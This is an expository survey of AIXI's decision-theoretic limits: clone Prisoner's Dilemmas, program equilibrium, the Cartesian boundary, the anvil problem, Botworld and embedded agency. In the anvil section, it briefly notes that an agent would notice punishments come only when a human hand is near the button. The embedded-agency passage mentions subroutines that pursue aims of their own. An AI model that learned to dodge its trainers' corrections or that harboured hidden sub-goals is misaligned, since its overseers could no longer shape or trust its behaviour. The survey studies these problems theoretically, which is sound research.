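Leike and colleagues (2016) used the set of all policies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This includes every computable policy and the best responses of AIXI-like agents to one another. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximate equilibria even when they don't know the game. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that simply maximize expected reward may not converge. If such an agent's prior assigns a high probability to any departure from its routine leading to zero reward forever, it will never test that belief, even while it loses most rounds to an opponent it could easily beat. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) later found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the result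 for the case Kalai and Lehrer had posed, in which expected-reward maximizers play a known repeated game. They supplied the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

These results fix the failure of representation but do not produce cooperation in the one-shot game, whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Patient players can sustain cooperation if the game repeats forever. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and suppose a reward counts γ times as much for each round of delay. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is at least as good if γ is one half or more. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the convergence theorems do not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Being copies makes no difference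 here, because the threat of retaliation works just as well between strangers.

### Programs that read each other

Being a copy does matter if players choose programs instead of moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Since neither has a reason to switch, the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

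The arrangement is fragile, because a single extra space in one of the programs leads to mutual defection. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. In a simple example, a program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate, given enough time to search, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C. Let C be the claim that both programs cooperate. If C has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The system can prove this itself, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C. The programs needn't be identical, and neither has to simulate the other.

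AIXI-tl also searches for proofs, but only to check that no candidate program overestimates its own expected reward. In the message Dai quoted in 2002, Hutter remarked that logic plays a role in his resource-bounded model's decisions but not in the unrestricted model. Neither agent searches for proofs about what another player will do.

Program equilibrium also doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential reasoners. Submitting a program affects the other player's move, because the other player's program reads it and responds. A causal reasoner can therefore justify cooperating. But in Yudkowsky's game the contestant is already running, and its move doesn't change anything the clone reads.

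### Agents that learn from their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues, a group at Google that includes Hutter, built evidential reasoning into a successor to AIXI. Their agent keeps beliefs about "universes" rather than about an environment. Each universe generates both the agent's actions and everything it perceives, so each action the agent takes or considers is evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about any similar agents there.

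An agent needs more than self-prediction to learn about a clone from its own behavior. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant, predicts its own behavior but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the environment, which includes the clone. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their own self-predicting agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one if its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent.

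Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents with the same prior. Each cares only about the current round, so neither fears retaliation. Neither knows that the other is its copy, so each gives probability α to that hypothesis and 1 − α to the other player's policy being an independent draw from the same pool. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is better once the copy hypothesis has a probability above one half.

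Suppose α, the prior probability of the copy hypothesis, is 0.1, and a policy from the pool has a 50% chance of defecting in each early round. The agents begin by defecting. Each round in which their moves match raises the probability of the copy hypothesis, which reaches 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α is too small, though, they never cooperate. If a quarter of the pool were policies that answer defection with defection forever, α would have to exceed 0.2.

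The paper introduces two kinds of equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with others', and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a shared account of what else would change if an agent changed its policy. For example, a designer may have required all the agents to use the same parameters, so that changing one agent's parameters changes everyone's. If the agents are perfectly similar, mutual cooperation in the one-shot game is an equilibrium of both kinds, though it is never a Nash equilibrium.

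This models cooperation between copies precisely but gives only a limited argument for it. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential reasoning partly because it opens new routes to cooperation, and a causal reasoner would reject that step. The theory also takes as given what accompanies a change of policy, which includes the point in dispute. Finally, the concept of a subjective embedded equilibrium is permissive. When agents are uncertain about their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium under some beliefs, including policies that are terrible for everyone.

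Simplicity offers more independent support for cooperation. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so a prior that favors short descriptions favors copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links an agent's policy to its surroundings to some degree, but not that the link is strong enough to pass the threshold for cooperation.

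Meulemans and colleagues also show that an ordinary decoupled agent converges to cooperation if its prior probability α that the environment copies its current move is above the same limit as before. This confirms, for agents that care only about the current round, that a false belief about a copying device can sustain cooperation between clones. The evidential agent cooperates because its choice is a sign of what its copy will do, while the decoupled agent cooperates because it thinks its choice causes the other player to cooperate. They consider a large α harder to justify for the decoupled agent, since the copying environment is an ad hoc addition. That is doubtful for AIXI, because a program that returns its input as the other player's move is very short, so AIXI's prior gives it considerable weight wherever the order of play allows that hypothesis.

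## Agents that are part of the world they model

An AIXI-tl running on a real computer would have hardware that can break and code that others can read, and its design accounts for neither. After 2003, critics restated the mailing-list objection in these broader terms. They often treated three different failures as one: not recognizing a copy of oneself, not foreseeing damage to one's own hardware, and not allowing for other people's access to one's code. Fixing one does not necessarily fix the other two.

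### The Cartesian boundary

Every hypothesis that AIXI considers is a program that takes in actions and returns percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. The program that chooses the actions is outside all of these hypotheses and exchanges only action and percept symbols with them. Critics call this separation the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suspect that his mind is running inside the game.

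The boundary between agent and environment appears in the row of "max" signs in AIXI's equation. Each represents a future choice that AIXI will supposedly make by the same rule it uses now, which Yudkowsky (2015) described as an assumption that the agent's future selves will keep updating and maximizing. The equation sums over everything the environment might return, but not over ways the environment might interfere with those choices.

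Suppose pressing a red button earns the agent 2 points at once but damages its processor, so that it acts at random for the next ten rounds. In each of those rounds, one of two buttons gives 1 point, and the agent knows which. Pressing red is worth 2 + 5 = 7 points on average, and leaving it alone is worth 10. AIXI's formula can give 12 for pressing red, because it assumes the agent will still choose correctly in all ten rounds.

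The boundary handicaps AIXI less than this suggests. AIXI's mixture also contains a world in which a coin toss replaces AIXI's output once someone has pressed red. That hypothesis puts the fault in the wiring instead of the processor but predicts the same rewards. If AIXI gives it probability p, pressing red is worth 12 − 5p, so AIXI doesn't press the button when p is above 0.4. An AIXI researcher who commented anonymously on these criticisms argued more generally that if damage changes the agent's actions in a computable way, the result is just another computable environment. It is unclear whether AIXI would give such environments enough weight before the damage happened.

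### Recognizing a twin

In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky called AIXI awfully stupid for a mind of infinite power because it "can't even recognize itself in a mirror". Shane Legg asked in the comments whether anyone had proved this, and offered to pass a proof on to Hutter. Yudkowsky pointed him to the "breaking AIXI-tl" thread and said that the subject would need a separate post. Legg guessed that AIXI-tl could be broken. He thought AIXI probably could be too, in some senses, but did not know whether those senses mattered. Readers who looked for the separate post in 2011 found only the old thread.

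Another commenter pointed out that AIXI, given a webcam and a mirror, would eventually learn to print "I recognize myself" if that earned it a reward. This is consistent with the 2003 argument, which is that AIXI cannot get from "that machine behaves like me" to "whatever I choose, it chooses".

Rob Bensinger's *The problem with AIXI* (2014) is a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Rob argues that two physically identical AIXI-type agents "could never fully understand each other", and that neither could draw conclusions about its own computations from its twin's. He says this is because neither AIXI nor AIXI-tl is in its own hypothesis class. People, by contrast, can see others suffer brain damage or die and conclude that the same could happen to them. Xia replies that small minds routinely use abstractions to think about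 larger things, as when a brain thinks about a galaxy.

A reader then proposed putting AIXI-type agents in front of mirrors with cameras, letting them move their limbs, and lighting up a smiling face whenever they got a reward, then putting them in a room together. Someone objected that an agent would learn nothing about death from seeing its twin destroyed, because its own input would continue. The reader added a socket through which each agent could read the others' observations and rewards. The shortest program that explains all these streams might produce the agent's own stream in the same way as the others'. If an anvil then fell on one agent, the others would read garbage from its socket and have a reason to avoid anvils.

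This might well teach an agent to be cautious about anvils, since that takes only a rough model of its twin. It would not solve the clone game, because AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and so leave out the decision process that the two clones share.

### A self-model that makes things worse

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) that failing to recognize oneself in a mirror would be a mild problem compared with what happens if AIXI learns physics. He imagined a physical approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one wire coming in and one going out. The agent can work out the laws of the universe around it. Two models then fit everything it has seen:

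- **Model 1:** The agent's outputs set the signal on the outgoing wire, and physics determines the rest.
- **Model 2:** The agent's outputs do nothing. Physics alone, including the physics of the computer in the box, produces the signal.

Model 1 is longer because it has to specify where in the universe the outputs take over. Christiano put this at 10,000 bits, which he considered optimistic. Model 2 would then have 2^10,000 times as much weight. But in Model 2 every action leads to the same reward, so it gives the agent no guidance. The agent's behavior would depend on other models shorter than Model 1, many of which are bizarre. In Christiano's example, the agent's outputs do nothing unless it produces one particular string of 19 binary digits, which brings a large reward. The agent tries the string, gets nothing, and moves on to the next one.

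Christiano thought the agent might avoid the problem because it cannot simulate the computer it runs on. It can therefore never fully confirm that Model 2 predicts its outputs correctly, whereas it can easily check Model 1. He thought this protection was fragile, partly because it would probably disappear if the agent could watch its own hardware. If so, the mirrors and cameras that defenders of AIXI recommend would cause the problem.

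One commenter objected that the bizarre models should cancel out, since for every model in which a string earns a reward there is another in which it earns a penalty. They cancel only if the two models are equally long. If the reward model is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight, and the agent may have nothing else to guide it. Another commenter noted that AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input and don't have to explain them. This weakens the case for Model 2, since predicting the agent's outputs gives it no advantage, but Model 1 must still specify where those outputs enter the physics. Neither side has proved what AIXI would do.

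The dispute makes little difference to the clone game. Even if the agent settled on Model 1 and understood that an identical box stood next door, it would defect, because it would treat the clone's move as fixed by the physics of that box.

### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky calls an agent's failure to foresee damage to itself the anvil problem. An embodied AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* traces this to AIXI's definition, which assumes that the agent will choose the maximizing action at every step up to its horizon, even if something has predictably destroyed its computer.

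Bensinger argued that experience would not correct the mistake. In his dialogue, Xia suggests adding programs that halt to AIXI's hypotheses, so that it can represent the end of its experience. Rob answers that a program needs extra bits to reproduce the past and then halt, and nothing in the agent's experience has ever justified those bits. Xia offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for which 2 followed by zeros forever is a very good guess. Rob accepts the example but doubts that the memories of an agent about to walk off a cliff would contain such a regular countdown.

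Defenders of AIXI say that it needs no such addition. Some programs in the standard mixture stop producing output because they get stuck in a loop. Bensinger posted comments from three AIXI researchers under *The problem with AIXI*, and one of them treated these programs as a belief in death. This researcher put the prior probability of dying at time t at about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. The researcher thought that suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, though this needed a formal proof or disproof.

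Hutter's equation also handles such programs sensibly, at least in some cases. A program that falls silent before the horizon adds nothing to the weighted sum of rewards, just like a world that gives no reward. If rewards are never negative, no outcome is worse, so AIXI would avoid death once it thought death likely. But if rewards can be negative, it might prefer death to a long run of negative rewards.

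Another defense is that the programmers could train the agent by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger replied that the agent would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. He added that it might suspect a huge reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out, and that it would notice that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button. The first problem applies to any student with fallible teachers. One of the AIXI researchers similarly pointed out that no learner, human or otherwise, knows that anvils are dangerous before it has some evidence. A parent commented that only constant supervision had kept their children from being maimed or killed by this kind of mistake.

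The most convincing defense came from a reader who imagined AIXI running on several machines that share their data, such as one in each of five cities. When the machine in one city breaks, the agent gets no more images from that city and can no longer act there. After two or three such losses, it can infer by ordinary induction what losing all five would mean. If losing machines has also reduced its rewards, it has a reason to protect the rest, even without any belief about where its mind is. Bensinger held that AIXI could never recognize its own mortality, but he allowed that the best agents of this kind might avoid destroying themselves. The five-city case shows how they could if they survive some damage first, but an agent whose only machine breaks completely the first time can't learn this way.

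According to the commenter who had discussed the matter with him, Hutter expected that the anvil problem would not matter in practice, because the agent would learn about its body by watching what it does. One commenter on Christiano's post also reported an argument that a modified AIXI, able to learn from actions it did not choose itself, could be taught to avoid anvils. Improvements to the hardware are harder to foresee than damage, because an agent can model a weaker version of itself reasonably well but cannot yet work out the answers it would need to predict the choices of a much stronger one.

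### Code that others can read

In 2014 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, designed a game that AIXI-tl loses no matter how much it learns. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots move and carry goods. A robot called Rob starts in the left-hand cell with cargo worth $1, and a second robot, Omega, starts in the right-hand cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the left-hand cell are holding after five steps.

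Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can see in advance that Rob will keep the bargain. It does not try to simulate Rob. It reads the first eight of Rob's memory registers and checks that they contain a simple program, in a prescribed form, that will drop the cargo and then wait. To win, Rob must do the following:

1. Move to the right-hand cell, where Omega can inspect it.
2. Put the required program into its first eight registers.
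3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Carry it back to the left-hand cell.

A short program written for this game scores $100. If Rob runs AIXI-tl, the most AIXI-tl can get is the $1 for staying home. It writes only to the register that holds Rob's next command, while the registers that Omega reads hold AIXI-tl's own code. Repeating the game thousands of times or increasing l or t doesn't help. The uncomputable AIXI would fail in the same way.

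Several readers blamed how AIXI-tl was connected to its robot. One suggested running AIXI-tl in a protected part of the machine and letting each "action" be a whole program that controls the robot for a while before a backup restores AIXI-tl. In principle, the agent could then satisfy Omega. The game's designer agreed that some variant of this could probably be made useful, but thought it was a backwards way to study self-modification. Once an agent can overwrite itself, the proofs about AIXI-tl no longer apply to it. A human would also fail the test, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands on request.

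The game is also less fair than Yudkowsky's, which scores agents only on how they would move. If a robot's registers were in the wrong format, Omega would turn it away even if it was certain to drop its cargo. AIXI-tl loses because it cannot control something that affects its reward, and it would still lose if it understood Omega perfectly.

The same researcher gave a more realistic example, in which Rob plays against Omega, who can measure the heat of Rob's processor. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but has to do a long computation to find out how. A suspicious Omega therefore defects whenever Rob's processor warms up. In Rob's place, AIXI-tl can't pause its own huge computation, so its processor is always hot and it always gets 1. One reader suggested a possible solution. If Rob is always hot but usually cooperates,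 Omega can't infer anything from its temperature and would do better to ignore it, though this depends on Omega being willing to learn.

### From AIXI to embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI gathered these problems and others into a research program in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and AIXI is a good theoretical model of him. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she acts in. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of herself there.

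Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas. The first is decision theory, where she has to work out what would follow from actions she will not take, including when the environment contains copies or reliable predictions of her. Second, she needs a model of a world too large to fit in her head. Third, she has to build or become more capable successors that still pursue her goals. Fourth, she has to keep the parts of her own mind from working against her, since a search for good plans may produce a subroutine with aims of its own. Yudkowsky's clone game belongs to the first area, and most of the rest goes well beyond what he raised on the mailing list.

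The thread itself is rarely mentioned in this literature. Yudkowsky pointed to it in 2008, but Christiano credited the mirror point to the forum Less Wrong, and Bensinger did not list the thread in his references.

### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Most of these criticisms were informal, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to see which failures they could prove. They tried the most direct way of removing the boundary between agent and environment, which people had usually assumed, without checking, would fail. Their "joint AIXI" applies one universal mixture to the whole history, so each hypothesis is now a program that generates both actions and percepts. An action therefore changes the weights of the hypotheses, as in evidential reasoning.

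The main negative result concerns a simple environment in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter showed that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's mixture never assigns this pattern a reliably high probability. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level, because the copying program is one of its hypotheses. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis must also predict the actions, so the copying rule is only part of one. Hypotheses that include the rule can lose weight to programs that predict the actions better and the percepts worse.

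The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, in a sequence that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter chose this worst case because AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. The theorem therefore shows that learning can fail, but not that it would fail in a deployed agent. It also does not cover copies, anvils or readable code.

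The mixture's original probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at every step reverses the result for deterministic environments. Joint AIXI's predictions then become correct in the limit in every computable deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Rescaling also matters for the anvil problem, because the missing probability is what the mixture assigns to the interaction ending. Without it, the agent no longer has the belief in death that AIXI's defenders had found in the original.

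Wyeth and Hutter also assessed more elaborate repairs. They noted that Self-AIXI is less general than joint AIXI because it treats agent and environment as independent. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a set of bits on the environment's tape. This seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter were not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They preferred the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, whose hypotheses cover its own actions. A program with access to random numbers can also approximate this version ever more closely. Its serious limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so they could not say how it would treat the chance to improve itself.
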